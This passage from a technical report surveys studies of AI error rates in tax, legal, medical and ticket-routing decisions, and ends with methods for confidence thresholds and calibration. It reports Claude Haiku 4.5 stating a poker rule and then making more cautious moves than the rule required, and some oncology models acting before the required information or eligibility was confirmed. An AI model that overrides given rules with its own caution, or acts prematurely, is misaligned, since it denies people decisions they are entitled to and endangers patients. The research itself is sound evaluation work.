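When the researchers allowed an error of up to $5 per line, its share of correct returns rose to 52%. Much of the difference came from calculating the tax with the wrong method. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 charged 10% on the first $16,550 and 12% on the rest, which gives $2,789. But people with taxable incomes below $100,000 must use the official tax table, which sets a single tax of $2,792 for heads of household with at least $26,000 but less than $26,050. In more serious errors, models misjudged who was eligible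 for tax credits, and one invented line numbers for a form.

Models improved in the little over a year between TaxCalcBench's 32% and TaxLab's 64%, but comparing the two scores doesn't measure by how much. TaxCalcBench supplied every fact and tested only calculation, while TaxLab withholds facts and provides guidance and tools. They also differ in their cases, tax years and checked fields.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) also supplied the rules and the facts, and selected especially hard cases. When models answered directly, the best scores were 41% on federal tax (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 38% on airline baggage fees (OpenAI's o3). These models are now old, and the tax figure is based on only 35 cases. A large share of the failures were wrong answers rather than output that the test software couldn't read. Scores changed considerably when the models translated the rules into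 code, as a later section discusses.

### Stating a rule and then breaking it

When a model gets an answer wrong on a tax return, we can't tell from the answer whether it misread the facts or misapplied the rule. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these errors by having models play poker under a simple written rule.

The rule compares equity, which is the player's chance of winning the hand, with pot odds, which are the amount needed to stay in as a share of the pot once that amount is added. The player should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. Before each move, the model had to write down its estimates of both numbers, state the rule and give its decision. Wang's software estimated the true equity by simulating the hand 500 times and worked out the move the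 rule required.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made the required move in 62% of its 1,928 usable decisions. Wang sorted the errors into three groups. In the first, the model's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15. In the second, the estimate was reasonable and the model wrote out the rule correctly, but its decision contradicted it. In the third, the numbers were close to a threshold.

| Kind of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
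|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

These are shares of each model's errors. Haiku misapplied the rule in 11.3% of all usable decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. The DeepSeek figures are less certain because 38% of its responses ended without the required lines, and Wang had to leave them out.

In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly wrote that it should raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, but then it called, writing that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength". Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious in the same way. If Haiku couldn't compare two numbers, we would expect errors in both directions.

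A skilled player wouldn't raise every time this rule requires it, so some of the caution may be good play. But an office that tells a model to apply an income threshold doesn't want the model to ignore the threshold because a claim looks weak.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no judgements of its own. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and the share of required moves rose from 61% to 69%. In the spacecraft test, the warning about exemptions lowered overall accuracy. One difference is that Wang told the model to follow a numerical comparison it had already written down, while the spacecraft prompt pushed the model towards finding exemptions. Neither study tested whether this difference explains the results, so an office should measure wrong grants and wrong refusals again after any change to its prompt.

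Haiku's action differed from the decision it had written down in only 0.7% of cases. When Wang's software instead tried to infer the decision from Haiku's free-form reasoning, the apparent mismatch was 26%, mostly because the software mistook moves that Haiku had considered and rejected for its decision. Asking for the decision on a separate line therefore allows a more accurate comparison of a model's reasoning with its actions.

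### Agents that have to find the rules

In an office, the relevant regulation may be one page among hundreds, and the facts may be spread over forms, letters and spreadsheets. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models under such conditions in October 2026, using 240 cases covering tax, procurement, cybersecurity, software policy, database administration and games. The models could search files and run code.

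The researchers tested each model on the cases with three tasks: identifying the relevant rules, applying rules that the researchers supplied, and doing the whole job from the original documents. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on all three, with 62.5, 60.4 and 55.3 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest on the third task, with 27.0.

These scores can be lower than accuracy. When a model had to reach a decision, a wrong answer scored zero, and a right one scored up to 100 depending on how another model rated its reasoning. An average of 55.3 therefore means that at least 55.3% of the answers were right.

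The average whole-job score across the models fell from 76.5 on cases with three rules or fewer to 23.6 on cases with 14 or more. It also fell from 62.3 to 26.4 as the chains of rules that depend on each other grew longer. The subject seems to matter too. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86 on tax cases and 27 on procurement cases, even though tax cases involved more rules on average (12, compared with nine).

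#### Where the agents went wrong

Yuan and colleagues classified GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on the whole job by the earliest decisive error: not finding the necessary material, choosing the wrong rules from the material it had, applying the right rules wrongly, or reporting the result wrongly. Choosing the wrong rules accounted for 54.9% of failures.

Supplying the right rules raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score by only five points, from 55.3 to 60.4. The most likely reason is that many cases contained more than one obstacle. The researchers labelled only the earliest error in each case, so a model that chose the wrong rule might also have misapplied the right one.

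In some cases, though, supplying the missing rule corrected the answer. In one example, a taxpayer had a short-term capital loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000. The rules require netting the two to get a $30,000 gain before doing later calculations. Qwen3.8-Flash searched the original documents, missed the netting rule and treated the $5,000 loss as the overall result. It then followed the later steps and calculated a tax of $16,564. With the rules supplied, the same model reached the right figure, $15,644, in six steps instead of 15.

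Qwen3.8-Flash also failed a game case in which it had found the rule it needed. A protective spell saves a character the first time an injury would reduce them to zero health, and then ends. The model kept the spell active after its first use, so the character survived later injuries that should have been fatal. The model's further checks on its answer did not catch the error. A benefits system could make a similar mistake by counting a one-off allowance twice.

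Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (*DAR*, 2026) gave agents tools to look up statutes as needed on hard cases from DeonticBench. The best results improved, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks while generating and reading far more text.

### How each kind of error shows itself

A model can wrongly refuse an application because it misread the applicant's income, missed an exemption, or stated a rule and then ignored it. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs a record of the facts, rules and intermediate results the model used, and sometimes has to run the case again with one of them corrected.

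| Kind of error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Missing fact | The return contains a value that appears nowhere in the file, and the model never asked about it. |
| Wrong input | The decision follows from the figures the model wrote down, but one of them is wrong. |
| Wrong or missing rule | Later steps are consistent with each other but start from a bad intermediate result. Supplying the rule may correct the answer. |
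| Dropped exception | Ordinary cases come out right, and errors cluster among people who qualify only through an exemption. |
| Misapplied rule | The model's own figures and stated rule lead to a different decision from the one it gave. |
| Outdated fact | The results are right up to a certain event and wrong after it, as with the protective spell. |
| Wrong calculation method | The result is slightly off, often by a few dollars, in many similar cases. |

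Of these errors, a misapplied rule is the easiest to detect in live use, because software can check the decision against the figures and rule the model stated, without knowing the right answer. A dropped exception is much harder to catch this way. If the model never wrote the exception down, its figures, rule and decision can be consistent even when it wrongly refuses the claimant.

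## Error rates when the decision needs expert judgement

No written rule determines whether an earlier court case supports a lawyer's argument, or which test a patient with unexplained symptoms needs first. Experts supply the reference answers for such decisions. The right answer may also be missing from the options, as when a lawyer's search returns five plausible cases and none supports the argument.

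*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

### When the right authority is missing

American judges often follow a citation with a few words in brackets stating the earlier case's holding, the point of law it decided. CaseHOLD, a public dataset, hides those words and offers five holdings to choose from. One is what the court wrote, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other cases. The correct answer comes from the court's own text, so the test needs no panel of experts.

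Demir gave ten models all 5,314 questions in the dataset's test set, first in their original form and then with a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 randomly chosen questions of the second version, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The other 3,644 kept their correct holding. Four models were decision models, which return a probability for each option, and the other six wrote text.

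| Model | Type | Accuracy, original version | Wrong commitments when no holding was right | Abstentions when one was right | Wrong commitments, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
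| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Mistral Small | Text | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

The last column, calculated from Demir's published rates, covers every question in the second version, including those where a model picked a wrong holding even though the right one was listed.

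When no holding was right, the text-writing models still picked one in 38% to 86% of questions and the decision models in 30% to 61%. In one question, a court had ruled that looking better in hindsight was not enough reason to introduce a remedy. The replacement holding was about remedies that a party had pursued too late. All six text-writing models chose it, while three of the four decision models answered "none of these".

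Jev was the most cautious model, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that listed the right holding. It still made almost as many wrong citations as Gemini overall. When the right holding was listed, Jev chose a wrong one about 13% of the time, against 10% for Gemini, and this nearly cancelled its advantage on questions where the right holding was not listed.

The comparison also depends on how often the right authority is missing, which Demir set at 31%. If it were missing from 5% of searches and each model's error rates stayed the same, Gemini would cite a wrong holding in about 11% of answers and Jev in about 14%.

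#### Caution and discernment

A model can keep its rate of wrong commitments low by abstaining often. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked a holding in only 22% of the questions where no holding was right, a lower rate than any model in the table. But it also abstained on 58% of the questions that had a right answer. After Demir trained it on 10,000 examples with correct answers, needless abstentions fell to 7% and wrong commitments rose to 38%.

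A model's ability to notice that the right holding is missing can be measured separately from its general readiness to abstain. The test compares pairs of questions, one with the right holding missing and one with it listed, and counts how often the model gives "none of these" a higher probability when the holding is missing. A model that can't distinguish the two would do so 50% of the time. pplx-decider did so 89% of the time, d1-ultra 86%, Jev 78% and GPT-6 Luna Decisions 73%. Jev's low rate of wrong commitments therefore owes more to a general readiness to abstain than to an unusual ability to notice missing holdings.

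An operator can make a decision model more or less cautious by choosing how high the probability of "none" must be before the system abstains. When pplx-decider was set to abstain needlessly as often as Gemini does, 4.2% of the time, it recognized 57.7% of the questions without a right holding, while Gemini recognized 62.2%. Gemini costs about 55 times as much per question. Compared the same way, pplx-decider and d1-ultra both did better than the other five text-writing models.

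#### Confidence in the wrong holding

The main study didn't collect confidence figures from the text-writing models, but Demir ran a pilot on 1,000 questions in which GPT-6 Luna gave one with each answer. It picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct holding, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. For the average to be that high, at least 55% of the wrong picks must have had a confidence above 80%, so a system that acts on any answer above that threshold would act on most of them.

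The confidence figures had some use. When Demir treated every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as with a check by a decision model. Finding such a threshold requires questions with known answers.

#### What the CaseHOLD results cover

Demir chose mostly inexpensive models and ran the text-writing ones at the lowest reasoning setting above none, so the results may overstate how often the leading models would make these errors. The study also used only one prompt for each type of model and one kind of legal question. Swapping one holding for another is an artificial way to remove an authority. In practice, the case may have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction, or not exist.

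Familiarity with the cases probably explains little of the result. Given only the citation, Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so it had learned much of the case law. But when Demir replaced the names and citations in 406 passages with fictitious ones, no model lost more than 5.7 percentage points of accuracy.

### Requiring two models to agree

Demir also tested a system that accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent every other question to a person. On 3,720 questions, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% (about 335 fewer), while needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7% (about 360 more). The second model added only about 1% to the cost.

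Demir counts a review as needless whenever the right holding was on the list, even if Gemini had picked a different one, so some of these reviews stopped an error. But the count leaves out the questions that the system rightly flagged because no holding was correct, and a person would have to deal with those too.

A cheaper pair, GLM 5.3 Flash with pplx-decider, gave a wrong citation on 12.8% of questions, fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of Gemini's cost.

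Both models made the remaining errors. On about half of the questions where Gemini picked a wrong holding, pplx-decider, a model from a different company, picked the same one. An office can't assume that two models err independently just because different companies made them.

### Removing the right answer from medical questions

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, ran a similar test on 2,382 medical questions. They replaced the right answer with "none of the above" and kept the other options. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. D3-27B, an open decision model with the highest overall accuracy in the study, fell from 82% to 67%, and Jev fell from 78% to 66%.

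A model might fail this test because it doesn't know the medicine, so Du and colleagues looked only at the questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form. Jev chose "none of the above" in about 70% of these, and Baichuan-M3-235B, a language model trained for medicine, in 55%. In the other 30% or so, Jev chose a wrong diagnosis or treatment when the right one wasn't listed.

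The researchers then restored the right answers and added an option to abstain. This made little difference, because most models did not use the option on the questions they would get wrong. Jev abstained on about 4.5% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was at most half a percentage point higher than its original accuracy on all questions. Kev-4B, a small decision model, gained four points but abstained on 24% of questions.

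An earlier version, Jev 1.13, gave 1,819 of its answers a probability of 1 across all 8,742 questions in the study, and 102 of those answers were wrong. No probability threshold could have separated these errors from the correct answers with the same probability.

### Whether reasoning helps a model abstain

The models in the medical study had to answer without reasoning first, and most of those in the legal study could reason only a little. More reasoning might help a model notice that none of the options fits a passage, but evidence in 2025 suggested that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

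*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. In a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they were built from, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on.

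The reasoning models often invented the missing fact. In other cases they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. With a larger reasoning budget, one of them, s1.1, got more answerable questions right but became no better at abstaining, and on one set of mathematics problems it became worse at it. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many more needless abstentions.

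*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even though they fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, the models have more difficulty abstaining than recognising that a problem is unsolvable.

These models are now old, but small open models still showed the same weakness in September 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than both the ordinary versions and 83 people who answered a sample of the questions. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but then carried on.

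Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models, rewarding them for handling each question correctly and penalising them for continuing to reason once they had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because their training rewards guessing. It also suggests that models can reason and still abstain if training rewards both. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much a higher reasoning setting would reduce the error rates on CaseHOLD.

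### Acting too soon in cancer care

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer patients. For 1,586 of them, the reference answer was the next step in the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. For the other 419, it was the treatment that doctors had given in a published case of colorectal cancer. The published cases are a poor measure of error because journals favour unusual patients, so a model can be marked wrong for recommending the standard treatment. The figures below therefore cover only the guideline decisions.

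Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, getting 37.2% of the decisions fully correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worst, with 15.8%. On 35.7% of the decisions, none of the nine models was fully correct. The models had particular trouble recognizing that a patient now belonged in a different part of the guideline, such as when a woman's breast cancer has spread to the brain. The best model got 14% of these decisions right. The agents in RuleTrek had a similar problem with written rules, and their most common failure was choosing the wrong one.

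#### Decisive models

Zhang and colleagues counted two kinds of serious failure: acting when the guideline required more information first, and choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible for it. GPT-5.5 failed in one of these ways in 20.6% of decisions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20.9%. The other seven models did so in 4.2% to 7.7%.

Those two models also recommended action (going ahead, or moving the patient to another treatment path) much more often, in 27% and 33% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the rest. Their extra failures therefore seem to come mainly from recommending action more often, not from worse judgement each time they did so.

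How often a model stops to ask for further evidence can change sharply between versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 155 times, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, only four times. Serious failures rose from 104 to 331. The paper attributes the change to training that encourages models to complete tasks on their own. That is plausible, but the paper compares finished models, so it can't show what in their training caused the change.

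The results also depend on how often the guidelines really call for a pause. Zhang and colleagues put this at 84% of decisions, but that includes 920 they describe elsewhere as a choice between permitted treatments, so it isn't clear that a model was always wrong to act on them.

#### Naming the right step without taking it

In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the right next step but the final decision did not follow it. Typically, the reasoning listed the right treatment among several acceptable ones, but the final decision was to request more information rather than choose one. Qwen 3.6-Plus, one of the cautious models, did this most often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did it least.

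This resembles Claude Haiku 4.5's errors in the poker test, but the evidence is weaker. The scoring software only checked whether the right step appeared in the reasoning, and a model may mention a treatment without favouring it.

#### Checks by oncologists

Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the software's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them, though seeing the verdicts may have made them more likely to agree. Two other oncologists, who saw no model's output, checked 80 reference answers from decisions that no model had got right. Both rejected the same two answers. Bad reference answers therefore explain few of the failures on the guideline decisions. Only three of the 80 answers came from the published cases, too few to draw the same conclusion there.

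All nine models date from April 2026 or earlier, so their error rates may not hold for current ones.

### What medical advice leaves out

A doctor who asks a specialist for advice needs a complete plan, because omissions can make a plan dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces the NOHARM test to measure this danger in language models' advice. The models write their advice freely, and it is then scored as a long series of structured decisions about whether to recommend each possible action.

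The researchers started with 100 written consultations between generalists and specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. They added ten variants of each case with differences that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. They then listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Three doctors rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

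The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's rate was about a third lower.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These are harder to contain than a wrong choice from a list, because the system gives no confidence figure for a test it leaves out. A doctor reading the advice can question a dangerous drug but may not notice that an essential test is missing.

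The scoring probably makes omissions look more common than they are. Software built on language models compared the advice with the list of actions, and it often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions were of counselling or follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. The software agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. The percentages describe the contents of written plans and don't measure how many patients would come to harm.

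#### Comparison with physicians

Wu and colleagues also gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each. The physicians could use only conventional sources for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. The researchers scored the physicians' plans the same way as the models' advice, combining omissions and inappropriate actions into one score that gave severe errors more weight.

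The physicians did better when they had access to AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Many sent GPT-5.4 only a message or two and then left out good recommendations it had made. Their plans with all of its recommendations added would have outscored both the plans they submitted and the advice GPT-5.4 gave them, so the physicians and the model had evidently missed different things. Physicians may also write shorter plans than models, which this kind of scoring penalizes, although the instructions asked both for complete advice.

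Models could also catch what other models had missed. Advice scored 2.6 points higher on average when a different model revised it than when the model that wrote it did. But a second model did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final revision.

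## Choosing which cases the model may answer alone

A model that makes too many errors to decide every case may still be reliable on some of them. An office can let it decide the cases it is probably right about and send the rest to staff, an approach researchers call selective prediction. The procedure has five steps:

1. Get a confidence figure with every answer, such as an option probability, a stated percentage or the agreement between repeated runs.
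2. Run the model on past cases with known answers and compare its confidence with how often it was right.
3. Set a threshold based on what an error and a review cost.
4. Act on answers at or above the threshold and refer the others.
5. Repeat the check whenever the cases, the model or the prompt change.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs one unit, a wrong decision costs k units, and a right decision without review costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it without review costs (1 − p) × k on average. That is less than a review costs when (1 − p) × k < 1, so the system should act alone only when p > 1 − 1/k. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who formalized the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970.

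If a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as a review, the confidence threshold for letting the model answer alone is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in their scoring scheme.

The rule works only if p is the real chance that the answer is right. Suppose k is 10 and the answers the model gives with p = 0.9 are right only 80% of the time. Each of these answers then costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, twice as much as a review, so the office would do better without the model on these cases.

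Chow's rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get a share r of cases wrong, a review costs 1 + rk on average, and the threshold drops to 1 − 1/k − r. With k at 10 and reviewers wrong 3% of the time, the threshold is 0.87.

Estimating k is harder than applying the rule. Demir knows of no measured value for legal research, so the CaseHOLD study tried three values for how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. When the two were equally bad, a cheap decision model alone did nearly as well as any other option. When a wrong citation was five times as bad, combining two models was always better. When it was ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

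#### Letting the model apply the rule

An operator could also state in the prompt how answers and abstentions are scored, and let the model decide when to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for a confidence figure and added some principles about honesty. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when 2p − 1 > 0.4, or p is above 70%.

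GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of questions about obscure facts and got 35.5% of those answers wrong. If it had estimated its chances of being right accurately and followed the payoffs, at most 30% would have been wrong. Accepting the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence gave a slightly lower error rate, 32.3%. Averaged over three models, however, prompting with the payoffs separated likely errors from right answers better than a confidence threshold did.

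The operator has to state the costs, because a model may not notice that one is missing. The 2026 paper *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* withheld a necessary error cost from half of its test items. Without special training, models that answered directly correctly judged whether a cost was missing on only 11% to 43% of items.

### Costs in practice

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested thresholds on a public dataset of 47,837 IT support requests, each belonging to one of eight categories. It assigned a penalty of 0 to a correct route, 1 to a human review and 5 to a wrong route, so Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.8.

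The main test used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to score each category from the words in the ticket. Gupta trained it on 33,486 labelled tickets, chose the threshold on 4,784 others and measured the results on the remaining 9,567.

| Policy | Routed without review | Right among those | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route every ticket | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
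| Threshold 0.6 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |
| Review every ticket | 0% | – | 1.000 |

The threshold chosen using the second set of tickets was 0.6. On the final set, this threshold cut the cost by 38% compared with routing every ticket, and wrong routes fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets.

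The best threshold was 0.6 rather than 0.8 because the classifier's scores understated its accuracy. The table implies that the classifier was right on about 85% of tickets scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, above the 80% that Chow's rule requires, but on only about 73% of those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6. An office that applied 0.8 to the raw scores would have paid 18% more than one that used 0.6.

#### When the confidence carries no information

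Gupta also tried four language models, each with and without examples in the prompt. The best of these eight set-ups put 47.7% of a 1,000-ticket sample in the right category, compared with 87.9% for DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the labelled tickets. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave every ticket a confidence score of 100% and was right on 45.9%.

Gupta then used isotonic regression to convert the reported confidence into a realistic probability, based on how often answers at each confidence level were right on labelled cases. The method never lets the probability fall as confidence rises. GPT-4o-mini's 100% became 48% on every ticket, which is close to its real accuracy but, being the same for every ticket, can't show which ones it got wrong. At the 0.8 threshold, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to review. The eighth routed 19 of the 1,000, all correctly.

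The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage, because they were old and were given at most 24 examples and no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous". The costs were illustrative, but when Gupta repeated the calculation for the logistic regression with 16 combinations of costs, the chosen policy beat both routing everything and reviewing everything in 14 of them.

### How much a decision model could decide alone

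Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, measured how many decisions a model can make while keeping its selective risk at 5%. They tested eight decision models (including Jev 1.13), four open text-writing models, and several classifiers trained for each task.

The intent-routing task had 600 requests to a virtual assistant, each meant for one of 150 handlers. The workflow task had 2,000 decisions about invoices, customer service, security incidents and records of what AI agents had done. One of four social-science tasks was to judge whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack. The table shows Jev's results.

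| | Intent routing | Workflow decisions | Social-science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.3% | 73.2% | 50% to 66% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.251 |
| Coverage at 5% risk, best threshold in hindsight | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Coverage, threshold chosen on other cases | 93% | 17% | – |
| Coverage with a statistical guarantee | 53% | 8% | – |

Rafe and Das picked the threshold for the hindsight figures using the answers to the test cases, which an operator can't do. With thresholds chosen on other cases, Jev's selective risk was 4.9% on intent routing and 5.8% on workflow decisions, so the workflow threshold missed its target.

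Jev was equally well calibrated on intent routing and workflow decisions, but the share of requests it could answer alone was about seven times as large for intent routing. On workflow decisions, its probabilities were seldom high, which accurately reflected how often it was correct.

The workflow figure may understate Jev's reliability, because the reference answers came from another language model. Rafe and Das report that when that model answered again, it matched such a reference only 73.5% of the time, about as often as Jev did, so some of the decisions counted as Jev's errors may have been reasonable.

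Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They tested the same version on 37 datasets and found its option probabilities well calibrated and useful for choosing which answers to accept. Probabilities that are well calibrated across many datasets can still be badly off on individual tasks, so an operator needs to measure calibration on the task at hand.

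#### Classifiers trained on the task

Rafe and Das found that small classifiers trained on a task's own labelled examples were usually more accurate than Jev. The best was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with fewer than half a billion parameters that does not generate text. It was right on 95.3% of intent requests and 79.3% of workflow decisions. On a separate set of banking questions with 77 possible intents, it scored 95.0%, compared with 82.1% for Jev. Simpler classifiers did well on intents but were no better than Jev on workflow decisions.

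Part of this advantage comes from learning how a particular dataset was labelled. In one emotion task, where the reference answers came from hashtags on social media posts, DeBERTa led Jev by 43 points. On comments whose emotion several human raters had agreed on, it led by 15 points. An office with thousands of past decisions might want a classifier to learn its conventions, but the classifier would also learn the office's habitual mistakes and need new labelled examples whenever the categories changed.

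#### Referring cases to a stronger model

Doubtful cases can go to a better model instead of a person. The gain in accuracy is the share of cases referred multiplied by how much more accurate the second model is on those cases. In one test, a small decision model called this-that-model-1.0 referred to Jev the quarter of intent requests it was least sure of. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 92.7%, so Jev was about 26 percentage points more accurate on the referred requests. The pair was about as accurate as using Jev for everything and cost 43% as much. However, the small model is derived from one trained on examples of this task, and most pairs without that advantage gained little or nothing.

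### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, temperature scaling can correct them with a single number, T. A model first gives each option k a raw score zₖ and then turns the scores into probabilities. With temperature scaling, the probability of option k is exp(zₖ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all options j. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled cases from the task.
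2. Recalculate the probabilities for many values of T. Rafe and Das tried 120 between 0.2 and 20.
3. Keep the T that gives the right answers the highest probability overall, measured by the average logarithm of that probability.
4. Apply the same T to new cases.

A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. If a service returns only probabilities, the operator can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives "refuse" 90% and "grant" 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. A T of 2 takes the square root of the 9, so the odds become 3 to 1 and "refuse" falls to 75%. The most likely option never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

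Scaling cut Jev's calibration error on the social-science tasks from 0.251 to 0.038. But the model still could not decide many of those cases alone, because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Even when a decision model answered only the tenth of cases it was most confident about, at least a fifth of those answers were wrong.

An operator who plans to use a confidence threshold should directly measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *System Switch* (2026) compared five decision models with similar accuracy, between 54% and 60%. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 60% of the time for one model and 89% of the time for another. The two most accurate models scored lowest on this measure.

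### Learn-then-Test

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on the labelled cases may have done so by luck, especially if the operator tried many thresholds and kept the best. Learn-then-Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, allows for this. Rafe and Das applied it in these steps:

1. Choose 50 candidate thresholds before looking at any data.
2. For each one, count how many labelled cases it would accept and how many of those the model got wrong.
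3. Calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 5%.
4. Pass the threshold only if that chance is at most 0.2%, which is the permitted 10% risk of failure divided among the 50 candidates.
5. Use the lowest threshold that passes.

The selective risk on new cases of the same kind will then be at most 5%, with a probability of at least 90%.

A threshold that accepts fewer than 122 labelled cases fails this test even with no errors, because 0.95¹²¹ is still slightly more than 0.2%. One that accepts 300 cases passes with at most four errors, an observed rate of 1.3%. This strictness is why Jev's guaranteed coverage on intent routing was only 53%, and why its actual error rate there was 0.9%, far below the permitted 5%. With more labelled cases, the test would allow an observed rate closer to 5%, and the system could decide more cases.

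Sometimes no threshold passes. Gemma-4-31B, a model that generates text, was more accurate than Jev on intent routing. But when Rafe and Das read the probabilities it assigned to the options directly, the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 99.9% on 96% of the requests. No threshold could separate its wrong answers from its correct ones, so it had no guaranteed coverage.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a similar method. It calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each candidate threshold, then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that limit below the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable. Their proof requires the operator to fix the candidates in advance and correct for how many there are. Their pseudocode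 does neither, so a developer who copied it would not get the guarantee.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over all accepted cases. A benefits system that makes 40 errors in deciding 1,000 claims meets a 5% error target, but all 40 could be among the 100 claimants who qualify only through an exemption.

### Errors that stay confident

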